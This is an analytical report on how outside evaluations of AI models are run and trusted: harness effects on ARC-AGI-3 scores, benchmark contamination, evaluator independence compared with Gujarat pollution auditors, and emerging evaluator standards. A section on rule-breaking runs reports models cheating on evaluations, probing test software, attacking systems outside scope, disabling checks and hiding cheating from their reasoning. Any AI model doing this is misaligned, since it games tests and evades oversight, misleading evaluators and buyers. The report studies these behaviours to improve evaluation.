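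Many reports of the launch compared Astra's 99.9% with Sol's 7.8%, but Astra's score came from the adapter and Sol's from the standard harness. The Next Web admitted that its own coverage had made this comparison without mentioning the difference. In the standard harness, Astra scored 62.7%, which is 54.9 points above Sol. The other 37.2 points of the reported gap came from changing Astra's harness. Comparing both models in the adapter would also be fair, but ARC Prize's announcement doesn't give an adapter score for Sol. That score would probably be well above 7.8%, since Sol gained 25 points on the public games when OpenAI changed the settings.

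Even the comparison in the standard harness partly measures how well a model writes notes. ARC Prize found that Astra wrote unusually precise and compact notes, including a shorthand for object positions and planned moves. A model that writes good notes loses less when the harness discards its reasoning. This skill is useful, but less so to a customer whose software keeps the reasoning.

ARC Prize also tested Astra far more extensively than Opus 5. ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026) explains that a short testing window left time to test Opus 5 at only one effort level on these games. Astra had twelve runs, each costing more than the $10,000 per run that ARC Prize's published policy allows. Enforcing that limit might have lowered some of Astra's scores, and more time might have raised Opus 5's.

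### Common settings or each developer's own

OpenAI's best argument is that its settings match the way people use its models. A harness can treat every model identically and still suit some better than others. The Decoder suggested that ARC Prize may have tested Sol through an older interface that lacked features Anthropic's interface already offered. If so, even the common harness gave Anthropic an advantage.

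ARC Prize also has a good argument against letting every developer choose its own settings, because a higher score may then reflect more engineering rather than a better model. The adapter also preserves reasoning that ARC Prize can't read, so outsiders can check less of what happened. And a developer that is allowed to choose its memory settings will soon want to choose the tools and the prompt as well.

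Chollet's distinction deals with most of this, because OpenAI's settings are general features that any customer can switch on, whereas the handmade harness in the Duke test was built using people's knowledge of a particular game. The distinction will be harder to apply to a feature that a developer sells to everyone but designed with a benchmark in mind.

Other companies' experiments suggest that Opus 5's 30.2% also far understated what the model could do. The Next Web reports that Nvidia built a harness with which Opus 5 cleared every level. Strands Agents, which makes an open-source toolkit for building AI agents, reported 99.95% for the same model with its general-purpose harness. These teams presumably used the public games, since ARC Prize runs the semi-private ones itself. A developer's competitors and customers can therefore discover under-elicitation too, if the test is open enough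 for them to run.

Developers look for errors selectively. OpenAI examined the harness after finding Sol's score disappointingly low. It would have had much less reason to do so if the harness had mistakenly raised the score. An evaluator that corrects its settings only when a developer complains will end up with scores that are too high on average, even if every complaint is justified.

It is also hard to keep test conditions the same over time. *Anthropic Opus 4.8 is new SOTA on ARC-AGI-3* reports that ARC Prize rewrote its standard prompt to explicitly invite models to carry notes forward. It did not retest the six models it had already scored, because that would have cost about $40,000. Two scores from the "standard harness" may therefore be based on different prompts.

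By November several models had almost perfect scores. ARC Prize's *Results* lists GPT-6.2 at 100%, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%, without naming a harness for any of them. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reports that GPT-6.2 Astra reached 100% only with a provider adapter. A buyer comparing that list with the scores from July should first look up the harness used for each model.

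### How much settings matter on other tests

The ARC-AGI-3 gap is unusually large, but evaluators have found substantial differences on other tests. Epoch AI varied parts of the testing process and collected other companies' measurements, and CAISI reported the effect of a prompt when it tested Z.ai's GLM-5.2. In SWE-bench Verified, which appears twice in the table, the model has to fix real software bugs. In tau-bench, it has to help a simulated user.

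| What the tester changed | Model and test | Effect on the score |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt and sampling settings | gpt-oss, GPQA Diamond | 74% to 80%, within the range of chance |
| Harness | GPT-5, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 11 points |
| Harness | Kimi K2 Thinking, SWE-bench Verified | Up to 15 points |
| Programming interface | MiniMax's model, tau-bench | 23 points, by MiniMax's account |
| Company hosting the model | GLM-4.6, GPQA Diamond | From about 80% to below 40% |
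| Developer's recommended prompt | GLM-5.2, mathematics contests | 5–10% higher |

The figures for GLM-4.6 come from Epoch AI's chart, as described in The Decoder's *AI benchmarks are broken and the industry keeps using them anyway*. Anyone may host an open-weight model, and some hosts do it badly. Epoch AI found hosts that cut answers short, returned nothing, or refused requests because too many arrived at once. One host never received the instruction about how much reasoning to use, so its three effort levels performed alike.

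In this experiment, Epoch AI counted a request that still failed after several tries as a wrong answer. In its regular testing, it almost always clears such errors before publishing a score. Both policies are reasonable, because a buyer who plans to use a particular host needs to know how often it fails, but someone who wants to know whether GLM-4.6 understands science does not. Hosts also tend to have the most trouble with models when they are new, which is when buyers are most eager for outside scores.

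Z.ai's mathematics prompt shows how hard it can be for an outsider to guess the right settings. It asked for an explanation, an exact answer and a percentage for the model's confidence, but gave no mathematical advice. Part of the gain may have come from making the final answer easier for a grader to find.

Settings generally matter more when a model has to work through many steps. Epoch AI has tested OpenAI's models through an older interface that OpenAI advises developers to avoid, yet its GPQA scores were close to the published ones. A model answering one multiple-choice question has little earlier reasoning to lose. On SWE-bench Verified, where a model has to read files and test its changes, OpenAI reports that the newer interface adds up to 3%.

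An evaluator can check its setup by reproducing a developer's published score, as CAISI did with GLM-5.2 on two exams. This check would reveal a badly configured server, but neither exam requires tool use, so matching the published scores doesn't show that the evaluator has chosen a good harness for agents. CAISI ran its agent tests in a simple loop, in which the model reasons, uses a tool and reads the result, and limited how many tokens each model could use. These choices probably help explain why CAISI's scores on SWE-bench Verified are relatively low. They wouldn't change the ranking of models if they held every model back equally, but nobody has shown that they do.

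### Tests that resemble the training material

Some settings raise an outside score above what customers will get. CAISI turned off some of the American models' safeguards for its capability tests to measure what the models could do without refusals. That is the right choice for judging how dangerous a model could be, but the public version that customers buy may refuse some of the same tasks.

A model's training can raise a score too, and outsiders have more trouble detecting this. ARC Prize found signs of it when testing Google's Gemini 3 on earlier versions of its benchmark, which use still grids rather than games. The model receives those grids as numbers that stand for colours. ARC Prize's prompt did not mention the benchmark or the colours, but the model's reasoning included "Target is Green (3)" and "Magenta (6)", both correct. ARC Prize concluded that its data was well represented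 in the model's training.

Training on the public tasks, which use the same colours, would be enough to explain the clue, so it doesn't show that Google had the private tasks. But ARC Prize believes that developers, by accident or design, have trained leading models on so many similar puzzles that the private ones no longer test adaptation to something new. A developer could ask a model to invent puzzles in the same style, have it solve them, check the answers by computer and train it on the successful reasoning. After millions of rounds, most private puzzles would resemble something in the model's training.

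Keeping a benchmark's tasks secret only partly protects against inflated scores. It prevents a model from memorising the answers, but if the private tasks closely resemble public ones, practice on the public ones will raise the score. Whether this is a problem depends on the claim. If architects want a model to draw floor plans, one that has practised on a million of them is a good choice. But its high score on a floor-plan benchmark would be poor evidence that it can handle any unfamiliar design problem.

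The private tasks can also leak, because they pass through the developer's servers. ARC Prize requires developers to agree not to keep them, but it calls the set semi-private because it acknowledges a risk of "limited leakage over time". It also releases a new version of the benchmark roughly every year and watches for suspicious changes in the gap between public and semi-private scores.

Sometimes the test environment contains the answers. IQuest-Coder, a fairly small coding model, beat much larger ones on SWE-bench. According to The Decoder, a developer known as Xeophon then discovered that the test environment contained the complete history of each software project, including later fixes. The model had read the solutions in that history. Any evaluator who reran the test in the same environment could have confirmed the score without noticing the problem.

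### Runs in which the model broke the rules

The answers were easily available to IQuest-Coder, but other models search for answers they aren't permitted to use. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) studied this in July 2026, in tests where a model must break into a simulated computer system and find a hidden string of characters. The rules limit which systems it may attack. AISI's *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* defines cheating as taking a shortcut by going outside the task's scope or doing something the rules forbid.

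All five models AISI tested tried to cheat. The Decoder reports rates of 7.8% to 14.1% across 475 runs per model. The models searched the internet for solutions, attacked systems that were not the target and probed the testing software for the answer. One model, given a task that AISI had accidentally made impossible, wrote and ran code on an outside service to try to get into AISI's own systems, which set off a security alert.

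These are rates of attempted cheating, and many attempts fail. They are minimum estimates, because AISI used another AI model to find the attempts and it may have missed some. More capable models did not consistently cheat more often, which AISI takes as a sign that training methods matter a good deal.

Hamin and Edelman, in *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations*, counted successful cheating in CAISI's past tests. On SWE-bench Verified, models succeeded by looking up newer versions of the code in at least 0.1% of runs and by disabling checks in at least 0.2%. Errors that small hardly matter beside the 11 to 15 points by which a change of harness can shift a score. On CAISI's internal version of CVE-Bench, however, the rate of successful cheating was at least 4.8%. Models were supposed to exploit a particular flaw in a server, but some flooded the server until it crashed, and the automatic grader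 counted the crash as a success.

Evaluators who find runs in which a model copied a hidden answer still have to decide how to count them. Suppose a model attempts 100 floor plans, completes 40 properly, gets 15 by copying and fails 45. Its score is 40% if the evaluator counts copying as failure, 55% if the evaluator counts it as success, and about 47% (40 of 85) if the evaluator excludes those runs.

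METR (2026) faced a much more extreme version of this problem when it measured GPT-5.6 Sol's "time horizon", the length of task, in human working time, that a model can complete half the time. METR detected cheating at a higher rate in Sol than in any other public model it had tested in its usual harness. In one task, Sol extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer.

| How METR counted the cheating runs | Estimated time horizon | 95% confidence interval |
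|---|---|---|
| As failures, its usual method | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Left out | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| As successes | Over 270 hours | Beyond the range METR's tasks can measure reliably |

METR did not consider any of these figures a robust measurement. Leaving out the cheating runs removed all the data for several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. Counting those runs as failures avoids rewarding cheating, but it may understate the model's ability, since the model might have solved some of the tasks honestly if no shortcut had been available. METR judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models based partly on the long-term trend and partly on benchmark scores shared by OpenAI, so its outside evaluation relied in part on the developer's own results.

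A buyer should count a run as a failure if the model cheated to reach the answer. The architects' clients have no hidden answer for a model to copy, so a score that depends on copying doesn't predict how well the model will handle their floor plans. Someone assessing danger should also record how the model cheated, because getting into a protected system is itself a capability.

Buyers and assessors cannot make these distinctions from the score alone. Somebody has to review the transcripts, the step-by-step records of what the model did. AISI found that asking the model is not enough, since models described their cheating as wrong less than half the time and often left it out of their written reasoning. AISI has people review transcripts for all the capability results it publishes, and Hamin and Edelman recommend using AI tools to help with the volume. An evaluator that has not reviewed the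 transcripts should present its score as provisional, especially when the score is surprisingly high.

### What each number supports

Scores from a neutral harness are useful for comparing models if the prompt, spending limit and set of tasks were the same. If the runs were clean, a score also shows that the model can do at least that well on those tasks, but it is much weaker evidence of what the model can't do. Sol scored 7.8%, for example, but could do far better. Similarly, a failed floor-plan test means little if poor elicitation makes capable models fail half the time.

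A developer-tuned score shows what a motivated team of experts can get out of the model. Astra's 99.9% is good evidence that the model can solve these games with OpenAI's memory features, which any customer can use. It doesn't show that Astra is better than a competing model whose developer had no chance to tune the settings, or how well Astra will perform when customers connect it to simpler software of their own.

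The architects should therefore decide how they would use the model before choosing which score to rely on. If they plan to subscribe to the developer's finished product, a test of that product is the best guide, even though the developer chose its settings. If a contractor will connect several models to the practice's drawing software, a test that runs all the models in the same harness is closer to their situation, and a trial in the contractor's own software would be closer still.

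A regulator assessing whether a model could help someone attack a power grid should look for the highest clean score that any competent team has achieved, because an attacker can choose whichever harness works best. If only a neutral-harness score is available and it falls just below the danger threshold, the regulator should ask for a tuned test before concluding that the model is safe.

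## What makes an outside evaluator qualified and independent

A regulator that asks for a tuned test has to decide who should run it and how much to trust the result. For medical evidence, Social Security law has a list of acceptable medical sources, which relies on state licences. AI evaluators have no such licence, so anyone who wants a designated qualified source has to define "qualified".

A qualified and independent evaluator should be competent in the subject of the test, have enough access to the system, be free to choose its methods and publish its findings, and not depend on the developer to select or pay it. An evaluator that fails even one of these conditions can mislead people.

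### How each condition fails

An evaluator of a model's floor plans needs to know about both buildings and models. An architect will notice a missing fire exit but may run the model in a harness that severely limits its performance. A software engineer may get the best performance from the model but approve a drawing that no builder could use. Desai (2026), in *Schellman CEO*, makes a similar point about safety audits. Technical evaluators understand how models behave and assurance professionals understand a company's controls, but neither skill qualifies a person to assess everything. This point holds even though Desai runs a firm that sells AI assurance and would gain from rules that require it.

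Even a competent evaluator works with immature methods. Anka Reuel, the Stanford researcher, explained in NPR's *This is how evaluators test if an AI model is safe* (2026) that results become less reliable as an evaluation widens from a model to a system and then to several systems working together. Governments have begun to issue advice, and in July an international network of nine countries and the European Union published best practices for third-party evaluators (NAAIMES, 2026). But an evaluator can follow this advice without having its competence examined, and a buyer can't look up whether it is licensed to test design software.

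A lack of access is harder for an evaluator to fix alone. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026) explains that developers decide who may examine their models and how, and that researchers who probe a model without permission risk losing their accounts or facing legal threats. Many rigorous audits need more than sending a model questions and reading its answers, and how much more depends on the claim. Ordinary customer access is enough to find out whether a model draws usable floor plans, because the architects will have the same access. But an evaluator would need to search the training data to find out whether the model was trained on the test's floor plans.

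Evaluators can also have too little time or lose access too soon. ARC Prize had time to test Claude Opus 5 at only one effort level on its puzzle games. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (2026), a paper on evaluators who work inside a company, recommends agreeing on access rights in advance so that the developer can't restrict them once a review finds something worrying.

An evaluator with full access may still lack the freedom to use it. In Desai's example, a firm agrees to examine only a narrow set of safeguards and issues a favourable report, which customers take as an endorsement of the whole system. The developer may also control the evaluator's notes or have a veto over publication.

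A developer's veto over publication allows selective reporting even when every evaluator is honest. Suppose a developer hires three evaluators to run the partners' floor-plan test, which a capable model passes 90% of the time and an incapable one 10%. The developer publishes one favourable report and withholds the rest. If the three results are independent, an incapable model earns at least one favourable report 27% of the time, and a capable one almost always does. The published report therefore has a likelihood ratio of 3.7, compared with 9 for a single favourable report that the developer could not have withheld. It raises the partners' belief that the model is capable from 0.3 to 0.61, while the single report would raise it to 0.79. The partners should therefore ask an evaluator whether it could have published a bad result, and ask the developer how many other evaluators it hired.

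An evaluator that depends on the developer for its next contract has a reason to be lenient, even if the developer has no veto over the report. Suspected leniency is hard to prove because a lenient report looks like an accurate favourable one. Measuring the effect requires comparing the report with a second, trustworthy assessment of the same thing.

### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

Such a measurement comes from the Indian state of Gujarat, where plants with high pollution potential must hire an auditor every year to measure their emissions and report to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) reports a two-year experiment, conducted with the regulator, on all 473 plants required to use private audit firms in two industrial regions. The researchers put about half the plants, chosen at random,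 under a new system.

The old system already had safeguards that looked strict. Audit teams needed relevant degrees and had to renew their certification every two years. A team could audit no more than 15 plants a year, and a firm could not audit the same plant more than three years in a row. The regulator could strike off anyone who filed false reports. But each plant chose its own auditor and paid for the audit, at an average price of about 24,000 rupees. Duflo and colleagues estimated that a proper audit of a typical textile plant cost roughly 40,000, so some auditors were probably not taking all the measurements they reported.

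Under the new system, the researchers assigned auditors to plants at random and paid them a flat 45,000 rupees from a central pool. Staff from engineering colleges made unannounced visits to repeat a random 20% of the auditors' readings, usually within a couple of weeks. In the second year, pay depended on accuracy. The half of auditors whose readings came closest to the repeat measurements received 52,500 rupees per audit, the next quarter 40,000 and the least accurate quarter 35,000.

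Near the end, the colleges also checked some plants under the old system, whose auditors did not expect a check. Auditors had reported that 93% of these plants were within the legal limit for particulate matter from boiler stacks, but the colleges measured 59% of them above it. Auditors had reported readings between three-quarters of the limit and the limit for 73% of the plants, but only 19% of the repeat measurements fell in that range. The auditors had evidently been choosing numbers that would pass without attracting attention.

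| Readings for all pollutants | Old system | New system |
|---|---|---|
| Within the limit, by repeat measurement | 55.7% | 61.5% |
| Within the limit, by the auditor's report | 84.5% | 66.9% |
| Falsely reported as within the limit | 28.8% | 5.4% |
| Likelihood ratio of a report of compliance | about 1.5 | about 7 |

False reports of compliance fell by about 80%. The likelihood ratios in the last row are calculated from the other figures, assuming that auditors passed every reading that was truly within the limit. Under the old system, a certified outside expert's report of compliance was slightly weaker evidence than a pass from a developer that turns half of its failures into passes. The same kind of report was several times more informative under the new system.

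Some audit firms worked under both systems at once, and their reports on a given pollutant were 18 percentage points less likely to show compliance under the new one, so better auditors did not cause the change. The plants also responded by cutting their emissions by 0.21 standard deviations on average. Most of the reduction came from the dirtiest plants, which had the most to lose from an accurate report.

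The experiment tested the reforms as one package, so it can't show what random assignment or repeat measurements would have achieved alone. Duflo and colleagues argue that the parts depend on each other. Repeat measurements give weak incentives if plants still choose their auditors, because a reputation for leniency brings in clients. Higher pay achieves little if nobody checks the work, because a plant can offer a bribe on top. They also have some evidence, though not from the randomisation, that linking pay to accuracy helped separately in the second year.

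### Ratings that the borrower pays for

Credit-rating agencies estimate how likely a borrower is to repay, and the borrower usually pays for the rating. Duflo and colleagues summarise a 2011 study by Strobl and Xia that compared ratings of the same companies from two agencies, one paid by borrowers and the other by investors. The gap between the ratings was wider where the agency paid by borrowers plausibly had more business at stake.

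A stricter method at one agency could explain a constant gap between two agencies' ratings, but not why they disagree more about valuable clients. The comparison is still weaker evidence than the Gujarat experiment, because nobody assigned the companies to agencies at random, and valuable clients may be harder to rate for other reasons. But it does suggest that the problem affects sophisticated firms with reputations to protect as well as small auditors selling cheap reports.

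### From smokestacks to models

AI developers mostly choose their outside evaluators, as the plants in Gujarat chose their auditors, and an evaluator that displeases a developer may not be given access again. Even an unpaid evaluator can feel this pressure, because an invitation can matter as much as a fee to a research group whose standing depends on testing new models before release. Certification, rotation and the threat of expulsion may not be enough to keep evaluators independent, since auditors faced all three under the old Gujarat rules and they were not enough there.

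Repeat measurements would carry over well to AI evaluation. A regulator could have a second team rerun, without notice, the tests behind a random fifth of each evaluator's reports. An evaluator who slanted ten reports would have an 89% chance of having at least one checked (1 − 0.8¹⁰ ≈ 0.89).

But the comparison would be harder to interpret for AI than it was in Gujarat. There, auditors and checkers measured the same pollutants at the same outlets with the same procedures, so a large and consistent gap pointed to dishonesty. Two honest AI evaluators could get very different scores from the same model if they used different harnesses. ARC Prize got both 62.7% and 98.6% from GPT-6 Astra by changing the harness. A regulator would have to require the same harness and spending limit before it could treat a disagreement as evidence of dishonesty. Its check would then test whether the evaluator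 had reported the result truthfully, but not whether those settings were the right ones.

Random assignment also needs a supply of competent evaluators. The Gujarat experiment drew on 42 audit firms in its first year, all certified for the same routine work. If only three teams in the world can competently test whether a model would help someone make a pathogen, the developer knows who might be drawn and can build friendly relations with them in advance. Gujarat's plants also had to let the auditors in or risk closure and the loss of their water and electricity, while most AI developers face no comparable penalty for keeping an evaluator out.

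The size of the effect probably doesn't carry over to AI evaluation. Some of the Gujarat auditors were apparently inventing numbers, and nobody has shown that the leading AI evaluators do this. AI evaluations are more likely to have a narrow scope, a generous setting or a tactful summary, and repeating a measurement does not reveal any of these faults.

### Current standards and rules

Several bodies have proposed or adopted terms for outside evaluation during 2026, mainly for safety. An auditor's finding that a company's monitoring works doesn't show that its model can draw a bathroom, so the architects can't base their decision on it. The terms still matter to them because an evaluator of ordinary capability needs the same protections.

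The most detailed proposal is *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, January 2026). It would have auditors attach one of four AI Assurance Levels to each opinion, to tell readers how much the auditor took on trust. At the lower levels, auditors rely more on what the company tells them and mostly assess a particular system. At higher levels, they check more for themselves and examine the whole organisation. At the highest, they can rule out significant deception by the company. Brundage and colleagues regard level 1 as the best of current practice and level 2 as a near-term goal for the leading developers, and think levels 3 and 4 are not yet feasible.

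This idea is useful for any evidence scheme because "independently audited" can mean anything from an afternoon spent testing a chatbot to months spent examining a company's internal records. According to the paper, no current audit can rule out deception by a determined developer.

They also want auditors to disclose financial ties, and want people to wait before moving between developers and auditors in either direction. Standard contracts would make it harder for a company to shop for a lenient auditor, and a body with government-approved standards would supervise the auditors. The proposal is less definite about payment, and calls for urgent work on alternatives to having the audited company pay. Many of the authors work for organisations that evaluate AI or hope to audit it, so they are partly arguing for their own profession. No regulator has adopted the proposed levels.

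The AI Evaluator Forum, a group of twelve research organisations, has a standard called AEF-1 that sets minimum operating conditions for independent evaluations and includes a checklist for evaluators to complete. METR, the research group Transluce and the biosecurity group SecureBio were early adopters. In September 2026 the forum published an open letter, *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators*, with more than 100 signatories. It asks developers to give embedded evaluators the same access as their own highly privileged staff, with exceptions for sensitive data belonging to customers and other outsiders, and to hold back findings only for a limited time and for reasons such as security or privacy. Under its conditions, evaluators could not accept any reward that depends on their findings, and would need funding they could trust to continue after an unflattering report.

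The letter's terms on access and publication are stronger than any the law requires the leading developers to accept, but its terms on selection are weaker because companies would still choose which evaluators to embed.

Bak-Coleman (2026) attacks AEF-1 in detail in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, pointing out that its checklist includes a question on whether evaluation staff "simultaneously work for" the developer or a direct competitor. Someone who left the developer last month, or is negotiating a job there, can truthfully answer no. Bak-Coleman reports that one evaluator was in talks with Anthropic about a job during METR's review of the company. By comparison, the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors about competing interests over the previous 48 months.

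AEF-1 also has a general requirement to disclose potential conflicts, and a conscientious evaluator would mention talks about a job under it. Bak-Coleman's own source for the METR case is a page of METR's disclosures. The gap is therefore more in the checklist than in the standard as a whole, but it is still worth closing because people tend to answer the questions on a checklist, and specific questions are much harder to evade.

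*Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) traces the forum members' ties to AI companies and to a common set of charitable donors. The head of one member organisation, for example, used to advise OpenAI on policy. Evaluators should disclose such ties, but they are weak evidence of bias in any particular report. People who understand frontier models have often worked for the companies that build them, and some left because they disapproved of what they saw. If a regulator excluded everyone with a past tie, it would lose many of the people competent to do the work. It would lose far fewer if it required evaluators to disclose past jobs and excluded those currently in job talks.

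European law goes further than these voluntary standards. The EU's AI Act requires developers of the most powerful general-purpose models to evaluate them and reduce systemic risks, meaning dangers to a whole society or market. A code of practice published in July 2025 describes how developers can comply. It calls for qualified independent external evaluators as well as the developer's own team, and for adequate access, time and resources. A developer may go without an outside evaluator if its model is similar to one already shown to be safe enough, or if it has searched and found no one qualified.

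Under the second exception, a narrow definition of "qualified" would excuse more developers from outside evaluation. The EU's AI Office is working on that definition, and in July 2026 it presented a plan for scoring evaluators on qualification and independence to experts from 19 organisations. The European Commission's *Requirements for qualified independent external evaluators of General-Purpose AI models*, published on 21 October, says evaluators should have expertise in the relevant domain and be free of the developer's managerial, financial or operational influence. The office says its views may change. Its scoring plan would most resemble the Social Security list, because a public authority would judge the evaluators. Unlike a list, which can only include or exclude an evaluator, a score could show that one has strong expertise but weak financial independence.

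The most prominent commitment in the United States is voluntary. On 29 September 2026, six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, the administration's term for AI. They agreed to internal controls, an internal team to check them, an independent external auditor or evaluator, and oversight by a committee of the board. The accord creates no new regulatory requirements, though Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* reports that President Trump called it morally binding.

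The accord had no dates until 3 December, when the companies agreed to hire an external auditor by 31 December 2026. The White House says the auditor's job is "to monitor model safety", according to CNA's *US administration officials met with signers of AI accord on Thursday* (2026). The auditors have no deadline for finishing, as Stan (2026) notes in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*. Minimum internal standards for the controls are not due until 31 January 2027, so a company may hire its auditor a month before it has set the standards the auditor should check against.

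Desai mainly complains that the accord does not define who is qualified, what independence requires or how to handle conflicts of interest. There is also no government-appointed auditor or common test method, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. Two companies could therefore both keep the promise with audits of very different quality. Meeting the deadline will show only that a company has hired an auditor, so a buyer should wait to see the auditor's name, scope and findings before giving the company any credit.

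| Scheme | Status in December 2026 | Who designates or chooses the evaluator | Who pays | Access owed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| *Frontier AI Auditing* | Proposal | An accreditation programme would certify auditors | Open, with a call for alternatives to payment by the audited company | Deep access to non-public information, in proportion to the assurance level |
| AI Evaluator Forum's letter and AEF-1 | Voluntary, with some early adopters | The developer chooses, within limits on ownership and control | Open, but no reward may depend on the findings | Equal to highly privileged staff, for embedded evaluators |
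| EU code of practice | A way to comply with binding law, with evaluator scoring still in development | The developer chooses, and the AI Office plans to score evaluators | Open, but the evaluator must be free of the developer's financial influence | Adequate access, time and resources |
| White House Accord | Voluntary, with a hiring deadline of 31 December | The developer hires | Presumably the developer | No stated terms |
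| Gujarat experiment | Completed trial | Researchers assigned auditors at random | A central pool | The plant had to submit to an audit |

None of the four AI schemes would assign evaluators at random or pay them from a pool, though other proposals include these features separately. Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* would have frontier developers pay into a common fund, which their industry body, the Frontier Model Forum, would help to start. An evaluator could then displease one company without losing its income. But if the same companies also decided who received the money, a strict evaluator might lose work from all of them. The Frontier Model Forum describes its member firms as using third-party assessments "where appropriate", which leaves the firms to judge when that is. *Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent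 Verification Organizations* (2026) sensibly treats collecting the money, choosing qualified evaluators and paying them as separate problems.

A law could give a neutral party control of such a fund. In June, members of Congress circulated a discussion draft of the *Great American Artificial Intelligence Act of 2026*, which includes a subtitle on independent verification, but the draft has no legal force.

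### Evaluators with interests of their own

An evaluator can be outside the developer and still care about the result. Bak-Coleman gives the example of Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. OpenAI named it an embedded assessor in November 2026, and Anthropic, OpenAI's main rival, had invested in it in 2025. The public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. AEF-1 would require disclosure of a competitor's stake but does not expressly forbid a competitor from controlling the evaluator. Two American heart associations are stricter with the experts who write their treatment guidelines. A panel member with ties to a competing manufacturer may discuss the affected recommendations but may not vote on them.

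If Goodfire did have a reason to please Anthropic, readers should discount its criticism of OpenAI and give extra weight to its praise of OpenAI, for the same reason they should give extra weight to a developer's admissions about its own model. Which conclusions an interest favors matters as much as whether the interest exists, and saying only that an evaluator "has a conflict" leaves that out.

A developer can fund a benchmark that looks entirely external, as OpenAI did with FrontierMath. Epoch AI built the benchmark and announced it in November 2024, but OpenAI's funding became public only in December, when OpenAI announced a record score of about 25% for its o3 model. Some of the mathematicians who wrote the problems had not known about the funding. Epoch AI then acknowledged that OpenAI could see most of the problems and solutions, and said it should have been more open with its contributors.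 OpenAI had promised only verbally not to train on the problems, and Epoch AI kept some solutions back so that it could check.

There is no public evidence that OpenAI broke its promise. But FrontierMath was not held out from OpenAI the way it was from its competitors, and access can help a developer even if it doesn't train on the answers. Engineers who know what the problems look like can choose better prompts or decide which skills to work on next. When OpenAI compares Astra's FrontierMath score with Anthropic's, as it did in September 2026, a buyer should ask which problems each company could see beforehand.

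Epoch AI was willing to publish a result unfavorable to its funder, OpenAI. In April 2025 it tested the released version of o3 and reported a score of about 10%, far below OpenAI's figure. The gap does not prove that OpenAI exaggerated, because the two organizations used different versions of the problem set and OpenAI may have used a more powerful setup. The funding is a good reason to doubt that the benchmark was equally unfamiliar to every developer, but a weaker reason to doubt the scores that Epoch AI measures itself.

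CAISI, the US government's evaluator, has no financial reason to favor OpenAI or Anthropic over the other, and DeepSeek does not choose or pay it. But it may favor American models over Chinese ones. The Decoder suspected this when it contrasted CAISI's finding that the gap between them is widening with the steadier gap on Artificial Analysis's index.

Artificial Analysis's chart does not refute CAISI's estimate of how far behind DeepSeek V4 Pro was, because a constant gap could be eight months wide. The two findings do conflict over the trend, but the choice of benchmarks could explain this without any bad faith, since CAISI gives considerable weight to cybersecurity and abstract reasoning, on which V4 Pro was weak. A national interest could still have influenced that choice, or the decision to put a widening gap at the centre of the report.

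Any bias toward American products is less likely to have distorted CAISI's individual results than its summary of the race between the United States and China. CAISI chose its benchmarks in advance and reported DeepSeek V4 Pro's strong results in mathematics. It also found V4 Pro cheaper than the comparable GPT-5.4 mini on five of seven tests, which an agency bent on promoting American products would have had reason to leave out. A buyer can therefore rely on the individual results with some confidence but should be more careful with the summary. The buyer should also look for figures from a non-American evaluator, such as the UK's AI Security Institute.

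An outside measurement can also change when nobody has an obvious reason to change it. At Astra's launch in September, Artificial Analysis's general index gave Astra 61 points and Anthropic's Fable 5.1 66. Artificial Analysis then revised the index twice. The first revision changed the scores to 55 for Astra and 57 for Fable, and the second put both models at 53.

Index makers have good reason to replace a test that the leading models have nearly solved, because it no longer separates them. A harder test lowers every model's score, so one would expect both models' scores to fall, as they did. But every index combines tests according to someone's judgement of what matters, and these two models were close enough for that judgement to decide which came first. The revisions could therefore help OpenAI even if Artificial Analysis did not favour it.

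A buyer who uses an index should record its version and date with each score, and compare models only on the same version. For the architects, the separate tests behind the index are a better guide than the total, because a revision that adds a harder science exam can change the ranking without changing which model draws better floor plans.

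## What users and the public can and cannot observe

The architects can also ask people who already use the model. Their evidence is easy to collect and covers work that no benchmark includes. But users may misjudge how much time the model saves, even when they accurately report what it did on a particular occasion.

Lay observations come in four kinds. A report of an event describes a particular incident, such as an agent deleting a folder of drawings. A judgement of overall quality rates the model, often against another one. An estimate of benefit compares what happened with what would have happened without AI, as when an architect says that a model saves her a day a week. A testimonial can contain any of these, but the developer has chosen which users to quote.

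| Kind of lay evidence | What the user observes | What remains unknown |
|---|---|---|
| Report of an event | What the model did, when, and after which instructions | The cause, and how often it happens |
| Judgement of overall quality | Which answers the user liked | Whether those answers were correct, and how other people's tasks would go |
| Estimate of benefit | How long the work took with AI | How long it would have taken without AI |
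| Testimonial | Any of the above | What the users whom the developer didn't quote would say |

Users are good witnesses to what an untrained person can see, which is the kind of evidence veterans' law accepts from lay witnesses. They can report that an agent emailed a client without permission, but they usually can't tell whether a beam calculation is right.

### Failures that users noticed first

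In March 2026 users began to complain that Claude Code, Anthropic's programming agent, had got worse. Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the decline to three changes the company had made. On 4 March it lowered the default reasoning effort. On 26 March it introduced a bug that, once a session had been idle for over an hour, discarded the model's earlier reasoning on every later turn. On 16 April it instructed the model to keep its answers short, which made its code worse. The harness that held back GPT-5.6 Sol on ARC-AGI-3 had a fault similar to the 26 March bug.

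Anthropic's staff and tests did not reproduce the problems at first. The instruction about short answers had passed several weeks of internal testing, and only a broader set of tests later revealed a 3% drop. The bug got through code reviews and automated tests, partly because it affected only sessions that users had left and resumed.

Users accurately reported forgetfulness, repetition and odd choices of tools, but they could not have known that three separate changes were responsible. Anthropic credits the people who sent specific examples that its engineers could reproduce. It found the early complaints hard to distinguish from normal variation in feedback. *A postmortem of three recent issues* (Anthropic, 2025) describes the same difficulty with an earlier set of faults.

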